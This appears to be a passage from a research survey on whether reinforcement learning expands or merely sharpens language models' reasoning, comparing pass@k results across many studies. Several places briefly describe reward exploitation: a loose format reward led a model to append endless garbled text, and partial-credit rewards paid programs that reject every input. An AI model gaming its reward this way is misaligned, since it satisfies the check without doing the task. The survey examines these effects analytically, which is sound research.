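SFT narrowed the range of the model's answers here too. On a separate set of 1,000 problems, the starting model gave an average of 18.2 different answers per problem in 256 attempts, the SFT model 8.6 and the GRPO models 4.0 to 4.4. But SFT also made some rare correct methods more common. One problem asked for a probability bound from Chebyshev's inequality, and the starting model usually answered with a normal approximation. It gave the correct bound once in 256 attempts, the SFT model 39 times and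 the GRPO models never. A few passes of SFT over good solutions can thus add more coverage than they remove, as Bansal and colleagues also found at 32 attempts.

The comparison does not show whether the difference comes from the training method or from how much each run raised pass@1. SFT raised it by only 12 points, about half as much as GRPO, and a GRPO run stopped at the same gain might have lost less pass@k. The limit of 3,072 tokens may also have favoured SFT. In another of Yang's tests, with a limit of about that length, the starting model hit the limit on 12.8 per cent of its attempts, so some of SFT's 24-problem lead over the starting model could come from finishing more often.

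## New abilities from long training and from combining known skills

Yang tested GRPO models with up to 4,096 attempts, but those models had trained for only 100 updates, on mathematics, which their starting model already knew well. Some researchers who think reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen a model object that such runs are too short. Others object that the problems are too familiar, so the model can earn its reward without learning anything new.

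### Thousands of training steps

In *ProRL* (May 2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. In the second version of the method, described in *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and reasoning puzzles. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, for a total of about 25 million attempts over the whole run.

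A run this long needs safeguards to keep the model's range of answers from narrowing. ProRL discards groups in which every attempt has the same result, and it loosens the upper clipping limit so that the probability of unlikely tokens can rise more in one update. It also periodically resets the reference model, as DeepSeek did, so that the penalty for moving away from it does not increasingly restrict the model.

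Whether pass@k rose at large k depended on the task. In tests by Wu and colleagues and by Yang, ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model on the planning puzzle boxnet but fell behind it at large k on counting animals' legs and on competition mathematics. The gains at large k seem to come mostly from artificial puzzles on which the starting model was weak. A low initial pass@1 does not guarantee such a gain. On graph colouring, the starting model rarely succeeded at the first attempt but solved every puzzle given enough attempts, so pass@k at large k had no room to rise.

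Longer training eventually stopped helping. After the first 3,000 steps, Liu and colleagues doubled the length limit to 16,384 tokens and continued training in two separate runs. One kept 16 attempts per problem, and the other used 512 attempts at each of 128 problems.

| Continued training | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 attempts, 225 more steps | 56 | 62.1 | 52.3 | 62.1 |
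| 16 attempts, 535 more steps | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 attempts, 134 more steps | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 attempts, 191 more steps | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

So many attempts are used because a correct solution missing from a group can lose probability when the update favours others. If the model writes a certain solution one time in 100, a group of 16 misses it 85 per cent of the time and a group of 512 misses it 0.6 per cent of the time. With 512 attempts, 62 per cent of the samples came from groups with mixed results, up from 41 per cent. The additional mixed groups included rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones.

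Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from too little exploration, not from a fundamental limit of reinforcement learning. The larger groups got the model past the plateau, but only by one or two points. The comparison used pass@1 and average test scores, so it does not show that the model solved problems that had been out of reach. On a few tests neither run improved consistently, and Liu and colleagues think even 512 attempts may have been too few for the hardest problems.

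Yue and colleagues also tried increasing the group size from 8 to 32 attempts per problem. This raised pass@k slightly, but the starting model still overtook the trained one. Their longer runs lowered pass@256, contrary to what ProRL's results would suggest, but those runs used a small set of similar problems, whereas ProRL used five families of tasks. Nobody has varied the length of training and the range of tasks separately, so it is unclear how much of ProRL's gain comes from longer training.

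### An early rise in pass@1024

Expansion and sharpening can also occur at different times in the same run. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning without prior SFT to a pre-trained model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active per token. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues call the first phase discovery and the second sharpening.

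The early rise could reflect a new ability, or the model could be learning to finish its answers and format them as required. Tang and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and another for the right format, so the model could earn a reward for formatting before it solved any problems. In a trial with a 104-billion-parameter model, a looser format rule led the model to add endless garbled text after its answer, so the final rule credited only responses that stopped properly. Training also began with a limit of 4,000 tokens per response, which doubled every 800 steps up to 64,000. The pass@1024 analysis doesn't control for formatting or for finishing within the limit.

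How much a model's pass@1024 rises from learning the answer format alone depends on how often it already uses a valid format and how hard the problem is. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 1 per cent of its attempts at a problem and, independently, uses a valid format on 3 per cent. Its measured success rate is 0.03 per cent and its pass@1024 is 26 per cent. If it learns only the format, pass@1024 rises to almost 100 per cent. If half of its attempts had a valid format to begin with, pass@1024 would already be 99 per cent. On a harder problem, where the reasoning is right once in 1,000 attempts, raising the share of valid responses from half to all would still raise pass@1024 from 40 to 64 per cent.

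Zhou and Li's Countdown run, which began with very few valid responses, showed an early rise of this kind. Two models that Yang tested, both trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning without SFT, show how much the starting model's ability to finish can matter. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose starting model failed to finish 78 per cent of its attempts, led it by 26 points with one attempt and by 38 points with 128, an apparent expansion. The 7-billion-parameter model, whose starting model failed to finish only 1.9 per cent, led by 14.5 points with one attempt but trailed by 2.5 points with 128.

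The early rise in Ring-Zero may still include new solutions. To find out, researchers could train a copy of the pre-trained model on the format reward alone and compare its pass@1024 with the full run's at the same token limit. Any remaining difference would come from better reasoning.

Tang and colleagues describe the discovery phase as unlocking patterns that were dormant after pre-training. They later call pre-trained knowledge "a rigid upper bound" that reinforcement learning cannot exceed. These statements are compatible only if the bound is what the model could in principle produce, rather than what it solves in 1,024 attempts.

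Another of their results suggests that a model has the capacity to learn much more than it finds through its own exploration. Reinforcement learning brought the 104-billion-parameter model to 71 per cent on the AIME 2024 competition. Fine-tuning the same pre-trained model on solutions from a model already trained by reinforcement learning brought it to 86 per cent.

### Combining recall with reading

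A clearer test of new abilities needs problems that cannot have occurred in pre-training. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (December 2025) wrote biographies of thousands of invented people, using 39 relations such as spouse, business partner and employer. They separated two component skills by using recall questions, which the model answers from facts memorised in training, and reading questions, which it answers from new facts given in the prompt.

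Combined questions require the model both to use facts from the prompt and to recall facts from memory. For example, one question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's chief editor. The prompt gives the editor's name, and the model has to recall who that person's business partner is. Questions require two to five such steps.

The tests have three levels of generalisation:

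- **Familiar paths:** the sequence of relations occurred in training, but with other people.
- **New combinations:** each relation occurred in training, but not in this sequence.
- **New relations:** at least one relation never occurred in a training question, though the model may know the word from pre-training.

Cheng and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in several ways. The table gives the percentage of combined questions it answered correctly.

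| Training | Familiar paths | New combinations | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on both components | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO, on the components only | 28.4 | 28.3 | 27.9 |
| SFT on both components, then GRPO on combined questions | 73.1 | 60.9 | 50.9 |
| SFT on combined questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |
| SFT on components and combined questions together | 80.1 | 62.9 | 43.3 |

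SFT on combined questions worked best for relations the model had trained on and worst for new ones. SFT on the components followed by GRPO on 12,800 combined questions did far better on new relations. GRPO on the components barely helped, so the model had to train on combined questions to learn to combine the components.

The same GRPO training helped much less when SFT had covered only one of the two components, recall or reading. Two other models, trained with SFT on a small share of the combined questions, had about the same pass@1 before GRPO as the model that knew both components, but they gained almost nothing. Comparing the models by pass@1 therefore could not have shown which one would benefit.

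The pass@k curves showed the same difference. GRPO gave the model that had learned both components a lead over its version without GRPO that persisted at 512 attempts, whereas for the model fine-tuned on combined questions, the version without GRPO caught up after 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds new skills if the model has already learned the components, and otherwise only amplifies old ones.

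That conclusion holds best for new relations. In three repeated runs, the components-first approach averaged 48.8 per cent on them, compared with 31.5 per cent for SFT on combined questions followed by GRPO. The two approaches did not clearly differ on new combinations of known relations. With a small Llama model, the components-first approach again scored much higher on new relations (36.9 per cent against 17.1), but it scored 9 to 13 points lower on the two easier levels.

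GRPO itself also contributed less than the contrast between 18.4 and 50.9 per cent suggests, since SFT on both the components and the combined questions reached 43.3 per cent. As few as 50 combined examples noticeably improved the model that knew both components, whether it learned from them through SFT or GRPO. The model was therefore probably close to being able to combine the components before it saw those examples.

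### Starting reinforcement learning too early

Cheng and colleagues also started GRPO from four points along the SFT run on the components.

| SFT steps | Training loss | Result after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | Poor at all three levels |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | Much better |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | Best |
| 4,000 | 0.0004 | About the same as at 3,000 steps |

Extending SFT from 1,000 to 2,000 steps raised the fine-tuned model's score on combined questions only moderately, but sharply raised the score it reached after GRPO. The harm here came from too little SFT, whereas Aphale and Liu observed over-training. A model that has not yet memorised who is whose business partner cannot learn to use that fact in a longer chain, and a reward for the final answer does little to help it find the fact.

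The last checkpoint was still a good starting point, although it had almost memorised its training data. Its entropy was little more than half that of the checkpoint at 3,000 steps, but it did about as well after GRPO. One likely reason is that each question has only one chain of facts to the answer, so the model had no alternative methods to lose. SFT had also covered only the components, so the model had not settled on a fixed way of answering combined questions. A loss this low would be more worrying in mathematics or programming, where many methods can work.

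Developers cannot apply the loss of 0.16 as a threshold elsewhere, because Cheng and colleagues generated their text from templates. Templates make most tokens easy to predict, and a well-trained model would have a much higher loss on ordinary solutions. A better check is to test the component skills directly before starting reinforcement learning.

### Problems just beyond current competence

The result of reinforcement learning depends on the difficulty of the training problems as well as the starting model. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025; ICML 2026) controlled both by pre-training its own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. Each problem required a known number of arithmetic operations, between 2 and 10 in pre-training. An attempt counted as correct only if every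 step and the final answer were right, so lucky guesses did not inflate pass@k.

They then ran GRPO on problems from one of four ranges of difficulty and tested each model on three:

- **2 to 10 operations**, as in pre-training. GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems the model had trained on.
- **11 to 14 operations**, where the pre-trained model still had some successes in 128 attempts. GRPO on problems from this range raised pass@128.
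- **15 to 20 operations**, where the pre-trained model almost always failed. GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 here too, although the model had never trained on problems this long.

Across these tests, pass@128 rose by up to 42 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands a model's abilities only if pre-training has not already covered the test problems and the training problems are at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. Easier problems teach it little that is new, and much harder ones provide too few successes. They recommend choosing problems that the model fails at the first attempt but solves within k attempts, and repeating the selection as the model improves.

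Differences in pre-training coverage can explain why researchers get opposite results from similar algorithms. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers heavily, and found sharpening. The same algorithm can produce expansion on problems that pre-training covers only in part.

A second experiment measured how much prior exposure a model needs. Zhang and colleagues wrote the same kinds of calculation in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. The pre-training data included problems of every length up to 20 operations in the first setting, but only the simplest, with two operations, in the second. GRPO training then used both settings equally, with problems of all lengths. When the second setting made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data, the model did not learn to solve longer problems in it. At 1 per cent, it learned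 to solve even those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 per cent.

One per cent of 10 billion tokens is still about 100 million tokens. The experiment does not show whether a large model, which has been trained on many related settings, would need the same share or the same number of tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, a stage of next-token prediction on selected data between pre-training and reinforcement learning. They gave every model the same total compute and used problems with 11 to 14 operations for both stages. Spending 20 per cent of the compute on reinforcement learning with GRPO and the rest on mid-training gave the best pass@1 on new problems of that length. On longer problems, with 15 to 20 operations, spending 80 per cent on GRPO worked better, and combining the two stages beat GRPO alone by 10.8 per cent.

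### Composing functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the simplest case of combining skills. They used 25 functions that transform text, for example by removing vowels or reversing the letters, and gave each a meaningless name such as func_16. In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved problems with single functions while it could see their definitions. The researchers then removed the definitions and fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, so that it had to memorise what each function does.

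In the second stage, the model had to predict the result of applying one function to the output of another, with a reward only for the correct final text. The test used functions that had not appeared in this stage. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions raised accuracy on three nested functions from 5 to about 30 per cent, and on four from 1 to about 15 per cent. With reinforcement learning on single functions, accuracy reached about 90 per cent on single functions but stayed near zero on three or more nested functions.

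Imitation produced weaker results than reinforcement learning. When Yuan and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to the same pairs, it solved 15 per cent of new pairs and at most 2.6 per cent of problems with three functions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved 64 per cent of the new pairs and 27 per cent of the three-function problems.

They also measured pass@k at each depth. With one or two functions, the trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, as the sharpening account predicts, but with more functions it widened. For five functions, it grew from about 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. A test that mixes easy and hard problems can hide such a gain, because most of the average score comes from problems the starting model would solve anyway.

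Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also changed the errors the model made on problems with three functions. More than half of the starting model's responses ignored the nesting and dealt with a single function, and more than a third misread the structure. After training, the model no longer ignored the nesting, and most of its errors were mistakes about what a particular function does.

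The skill also carried over to Countdown. Yuan and colleagues taught one model the basics of both tasks through SFT, then trained it with reinforcement learning on the text functions alone. Its accuracy on Countdown puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17 to 35 per cent. A model that hadn't learned the Countdown basics failed completely.

One weakness of the experiment is its starting model, which had been trained on about 116,000 solutions, all for single functions, before reinforcement learning. That training may have caused the model to ignore nesting, since an instruction-tuned Llama model has presumably been trained on a lot of code with nested functions. Reinforcement learning could then have restored a skill that SFT had suppressed. Testing the original Llama model on nested functions, with the definitions in the prompt, would help settle this.

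### When combination fails

The effect disappeared easily in other experiments. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69 per cent on each skill, but almost always failed on problems that required two of them together. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded combining skills, and their own model trained on single functions failed the same way.

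*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with their result. Its models learned to solve small algebra problems and then received reinforcement learning on chains of three to five of them. Models whose SFT had included chains of two improved greatly on the longer chains, while those whose SFT had included no chains did not improve at all, although they could solve each part. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct reinforcement learning on chains of four text functions similarly failed, staying below 3 per cent accuracy. SFT on composed examples reached about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning from there reached about 50 per cent with half as many training tokens as the direct run.

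The length of the first chains may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues began with chains of two functions, which their starting model sometimes got right. The models in the other two experiments began with longer chains and probably had almost no successes to learn from. This would mean that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills only if the model already does so occasionally, as the edge of competence also implies.

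How hard it is to combine skills can depend on the structure of the combination as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, drew the solutions to Countdown puzzles as trees, in which each branch is a smaller calculation. Models trained by reinforcement learning alone could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, and puzzles whose trees had unfamiliar shapes. They mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and continued to have trouble with trees whose depth was mostly on the right.

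### Is a combination of known skills new?

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before by systematically combining abilities it already has. Their model learned such a skill by this definition. A critic can accept all their measurements and still say that the model learned nothing new, because it could already compute every function and only had to apply them in sequence more reliably.

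The same change can be both sharpening and expansion. Suppose a problem requires five steps, and the model has a 10 per cent chance of continuing correctly at each one. It solves the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts, so its pass@1024 is about 1 per cent. If training raises the chance at each step to 80 per cent, the model solves the problem on about a third of its attempts, and its pass@1024 is practically 100 per cent. This is expansion for the whole problem but sharpening for each step, since the model would almost certainly have got any one step right within 50 tries before training.

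Pass@k makes the claims comparable, though it can't be used to decide which description is better. Yue and colleagues count a problem as within a model's scope if the model solves it at least once in up to 1,024 attempts. By that standard, reinforcement learning brought many of the five-function problems within scope. Someone who still denies that the ability is new has to use a different standard, such as whether the model already had the components or already gave the solution any probability at all. The probability standard would rule out almost any new ability.

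The practical standard is more useful to a developer, because a solution that appears once in 100,000 attempts doesn't help someone who can run only 100, even if the model knows every part of it. Knowing which components the model has still helps to predict where reinforcement learning will work. A developer should first teach any components the model lacks, then look for training problems that require combining them.

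Experiments can address the part of the disagreement that is about facts. The gain extended to functions that the model never combined in training, which should not happen if training had only made particular sequences more frequent. Something more general must have changed, though pre-training may already have supplied it in a weaker form. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, another ICML 2026 paper, limits that possibility by using a model whose pre-training data is fully known. In pre-training, the model learned only chains of simple rules for replacing symbols. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

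### From artificial tasks to large models

Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks and small models (100 million to 8 billion parameters). Artificial tasks let researchers know what a model has already learned, but their component skills are unusually easy to separate. It is much less clear which skills make up a mathematical proof, or whether a model has all of them.

*Composition-RL* (2026) comes closer to ordinary practice. It joins existing problems in pairs, so that the answer to the first supplies a number needed in the second. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3 to 69.4 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.5 to 78.4 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter model. These figures are averages over single attempts, so the gains could be sharpening, expansion or both.

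Researchers at two large developers contributed to this work: NVIDIA's published ProRL, and those at the Chinese company Ant Group worked on Ring-Zero. Ring-Zero is the only one of these studies to track pass@k at large k in a trillion-parameter model. None of the before-and-after measurements described here used a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

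## Learning tasks that the starting model never solves

In the experiments on combining skills, reinforcement learning worked best where the starting model already succeeded occasionally. The starting model seems most likely to impose a ceiling on tasks where it fails every attempt that researchers can practically make. If a model does learn to solve such a task, researchers need to explain how it first succeeded.

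### Zero successes and zero probability

If a model fails K independent attempts at a problem, its success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/K) at 95 per cent confidence, or about 3/K, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out. Yet researchers often call a problem unsolvable for a model after 64, 128 or 256 failed attempts.

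| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 94% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 36% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% |

It therefore takes about 3,000 attempts at a problem to distinguish a success rate of 0.1 per cent from zero, or 1.5 million attempts for a test of 500 problems. A long training run includes many attempts at the same problem, so it can produce successes that the initial test missed. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, 100 groups of 16 attempts have an 80 per cent chance of containing at least one success.

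In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) retested a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on the 147 of 2,000 competition problems that it had failed in all 64 attempts. Its pass@8 on these problems was 2.2 per cent. GRPO on all 2,000 problems, with a reward only for correct answers, raised this to about 24 per cent within 400 steps, but at step 1,200 the model still failed all eight attempts at more than three quarters of the 147. On 22 similarly selected problems outside the training set, the share of correct attempts rose from 0.6 to 23.9 per cent. Ordinary GRPO can thus teach a model to solve some problems that it had seemed unable to solve, at least when most of the training problems are easier.

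Selecting problems by their results can also exaggerate what training achieved. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* picks out eight problems that one trained model solved within 16 attempts and two other models did not. The trained model was right in 9.4 per cent of those attempts, but in only 3.6 per cent when given 256 attempts per problem. A fair count of newly solved problems needs fresh attempts from both the starting model and the trained model.

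It is more informative to count the problems that each model solves and the other does not. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write formal specifications for programs, first by SFT and then by reinforcement learning. Within 256 attempts, the final model solved 33 problems that the SFT model did not, and the SFT model solved one that the final model did not. Chance cannot explain this difference, but the SFT model's deficit shrank from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so it would probably solve some of the 33 with more attempts.

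### A target sentence and a single AIME problem

Clay and colleagues controlled the starting success rate. They chose a film quotation, measured how often each of four Qwen models wrote it, and then made two altered copies of each model. They trained one copy with SFT on a mixture of film lines, a fifth of which were the target quotation. They trained the other with the objective reversed, to make the quotation less likely. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only responses that contained the whole quotation, with a deduction for extra text. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 responses that contained the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

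| Model | Unaltered | Pushed towards the quotation | Pushed away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5 → 99.9 | 28.8 → 99.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5 → 10.0 | 14.0 → 98.7 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3 → 0.7 | 8.0 → 92.5 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 → 0 | 42.8 → 100 | 0 → 0 |

The pattern fits the formula for informative groups. At a success rate of 3.5 per cent, about a quarter of groups of eight contain both successes and failures, compared with only 4 per cent of groups at a success rate of 0.5 per cent. However, the boundary between learning and failing may depend on the length of the run. Even Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps, and the success rate for Qwen3-1.7B had risen twentyfold by the end.

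Clay and colleagues then tried a dense reward equal to 1 − D/n, where D is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the response into the quotation and n is the length of the longer text. This raised Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8 per cent, but Qwen2-1.5B reached only 7.0 per cent and Qwen3-8B stayed at zero. But the reward can favour responses that lack the quotation. The quotation has 68 characters, so a 680-character response that includes it scores only 0.1, less than many short sentences that do not. The reward also requires the developer to have the exact answer, and it teaches the model to copy that answer.

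The mathematics experiment used one problem from AIME 2025, in which the task is to find the number of pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly in 3.9 per cent of 128 attempts. After training on this problem alone, it answered correctly in 10.2 per cent of attempts with a sparse reward and 92.2 per cent with a dense one.

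The dense reward drew on detailed knowledge of the solution. The equation factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y) = 0. The first factor is zero for 51 pairs in the range and the second for 67, but both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each attempt for five steps of this derivation. Each step earned between 0.05 and 0.25, with more for later steps so that the model being trained would not stop at the early ones. Attempts that ended in 118, the result of counting (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6.

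The results of Clay and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that dense rewards can teach a model behaviour it almost never produced before. The original model had a success rate of 3.9 per cent on the AIME problem, which gave it a 99 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. By the standard of pass@k, the jump to 92.2 per cent is therefore sharpening, and the dense reward made that sharpening much more effective. The trained model reportedly found valid solutions that differed from the one used for SFT in the altered copy, so it had probably learned more than the number 117, but it is unclear how much more without a test on other equations.

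The models that started at zero learned neither task, even with dense rewards. On the AIME problem, the suppressed model's average reward rose to about 0.6, but the model never gave the right answer. An attempt earns 0.6 for the answer 118, or for completing all five steps and then giving a wrong answer. The model may therefore have relearned most of the derivation while still avoiding the answer it had been trained against. A suppressed model differs from one that never knew how to solve the problem, so this result provides little evidence about the latter.

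### Partial credit, then full solutions

A study of programming puzzles provides stronger evidence that a model can learn tasks on which it starts with no measured success. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DELTA, which includes puzzles based on the 2010 game Manufactoria. The player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for describing the factories, so a model could not have seen solutions in pre-training. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept a tape only if it contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red.

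A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, which suggests an average success rate below about 0.02 per cent. GRPO made no progress when only programs that passed every test earned a reward. Rewarding programs for the share of tests they passed helped at first, but improvement levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. Partial credit can reward programs that do nothing to solve the puzzle, since a program that rejects every tape passes every test in which rejection is correct.

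Sun and colleagues succeeded by using the two rewards in sequence. After a warm-up with partial credit, they rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. The trained model also solved the test puzzles.

They call this jump "grokking", a term for when a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly generalises. Here the model also failed on the training puzzles until the jump, so the resemblance is mainly in the shape of the curve. Rare successes during the plateau could help to explain the jump. Each step included 768 attempts, so a success rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about three successes every four steps. Steady growth from such a low level can look sudden. If the rate grew by 2 per cent of its current value at each step, it would take about 230 steps to go from 0.01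 to 1 per cent, and only about 200 more to reach 50 per cent.

The paper includes two attempts at the same puzzle, one from before training and one from after, which give some indication of how new the ability was. The early program contains invalid syntax and rejects a tape as soon as a wrong colour appears. The later one keeps track of how much of the sequence it has found and continues searching after a mismatch. This is a standard method for finding a word in a text, and the early attempt already mentions it. In this example, at least, the model seems to have learned to use a familiar method correctly in an unfamiliar language, which still counts as expansion by the standard of pass@k.

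Training on some other puzzles could replace the warm-up. After some basic puzzles, one version of the model practised matching more general patterns, and another practised comparing binary numbers. The two families were about equally difficult, but only pattern matching prepared the model for HAS. The warm-up was not enough for a harder family, PREPEND, where the factory must add colours to the front of the tape. Partial credit rose slightly, but the model never produced a complete solution.

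Sun and colleagues tested wider transfer on a different task, in which the model writes programs that predict the path of a ball bouncing inside a polygon. The starting model already solved some of these problems, so this experiment does not show how far a skill learned from zero would transfer. They trained the model on six kinds of basic problem, including rotating containers, moving containers and gravity.

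| Test problems | Success after training |
|---|---|
| Same kinds, basic difficulty | 70–85% |
| Same kinds, easy difficulty (one level above basic) | 50–75% |
| Same kinds, medium difficulty | 15–50% |
| Same kinds, hard difficulty | Below 10% |
| New combinations of two kinds | 60–70% |
| Special cases with perfectly periodic motion | Near zero |

The success on new combinations contrasts with the weak results in *OMEGA*. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model can combine two programming skills by joining pieces of code, whereas combining mathematical skills often requires a new line of reasoning.

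### When easier problems help

Some dense rewards don't help when every attempt fails. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) showed this in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* by having a model find paths in star-shaped graphs. In the hard version, ten branches of ten nodes lead away from a centre, and the model must write the path to a given endpoint. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model never succeeded.

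They compared a plain variant of GRPO with three methods meant to provide better signals or more varied attempts:

- **VinePPO** scores each step by how much it changes the model's chance of success, estimated from several continuations before and after the step.
- **Progress rewards** do the same with continuations from another model, the "prover".
- **Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning** rewards the model if any of N attempts succeeds.

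All four methods stayed at zero. If no continuation succeeds, the estimated chance of success stays at zero after every step, so no step earns credit. Test cases and known milestones avoid this problem because they can give credit to an attempt that fails overall.

A non-zero signal was not enough for the model to learn to solve the hard graphs either. With provers that solved about 65 or 85 per cent of these graphs, half or more of the steps received a non-zero score, but the trained model still failed and often repeated characters until it ran out of space. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained. Faulty implementations are less likely to be the cause, because all four methods worked on small graphs that the model initially solved about 20 per cent of the time.

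The model learned to solve the hard graphs, with no change to the algorithm, when half of the training graphs were easier ones with five branches of five nodes. Other easier graphs didn't help with the hard ones. The model learned to check two branches and stop when the easier graphs had only two branches, and it learned to look up the answer directly when they had two-node branches. An equal mixture of all four types worked, so a developer may not need to know in advance which easier problems are useful.

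A model trained only on the five-by-five graphs already solved about 65 per cent of the hard graphs, so the hard graphs may have required little additional learning. Prakash and Buvanesh also tested only one model on one artificial task.

Results on mathematics problems were less encouraging. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) selected problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. Training on these problems alone eventually made about 6 per cent of them solvable. Adding an equal number of problems that the model initially solved about 30 per cent of the time sped up early progress, but fewer of the hard problems ultimately became solvable. Adding problems that it initially solved about 60 per cent of the time helped even less. Bonuses for higher entropy and rewards for pass@k did not help either.

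Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference", in which updates keep improving the model on problems that already earn rewards and slow its progress on the others. In a small experiment that paired one hard problem with one easy one, the model learned the hard problem slightly faster when the easy one was on a similar subject, and considerably slower when it was unrelated. That fits the results with graphs and factories, where the useful easier problems required the same procedure as the hard ones. Interference does not always outweigh transfer, since Zhu and Han's model improved on apparently unsolvable problems when it trained on a general mixture. However, a weaker model had failed those problems in only 64 attempts, so they may have been closer to what Zhu and Han's model could solve.

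### Hints from a stronger solver

When no related easier problems are available, giving the model part of a solution can make the original problem easier. Zhu and Han had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write solutions to the 147 problems, then gave the small model different fractions of each solution as a hint. The small model's pass@8 was 34 per cent with the first quarter of the solution, 54 per cent with half and 85 per cent with all of it.

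Training used 128 of these problems. At first, each problem came with a hint of any length up to the full solution. Whenever at least half of a group's attempts succeeded with a shorter hint, that length became the new maximum, so the model got less help over time. On the 22 problems outside the training set, 31.8 per cent of attempts were correct, compared with 23.9 per cent for GRPO on all 2,000 problems. Pass@k on AIME tests also rose at every k up to 256.

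Qu and colleagues kept the hint fixed. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a human solution that let the model succeed at least once, then trained on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. The model learned to solve, without hints, problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had left unsolved. Part of the benefit came from the model restating the hint in its own words. When they told it to continue without repeating any of the hint, it did better with hints but worse without them.

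The hints seem to work better in the prompt than as SFT data. Qu and colleagues found that many passes of SFT on the human solutions made the model memorise them and explore less. When they stopped SFT early, the model couldn't reason reliably in either its own style or the human one.

Cai and colleagues did use SFT, but only on a few solutions at a time. In each of three rounds, they first sampled 256 attempts per problem to measure difficulty, then ran SFT on 20 to 43 teacher solutions to problems that the model had rarely or never solved. Finally, they trained the model with GRPO on problems in a difficulty range chosen so that some attempts would succeed. The table shows pass@256 in per cent, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

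| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

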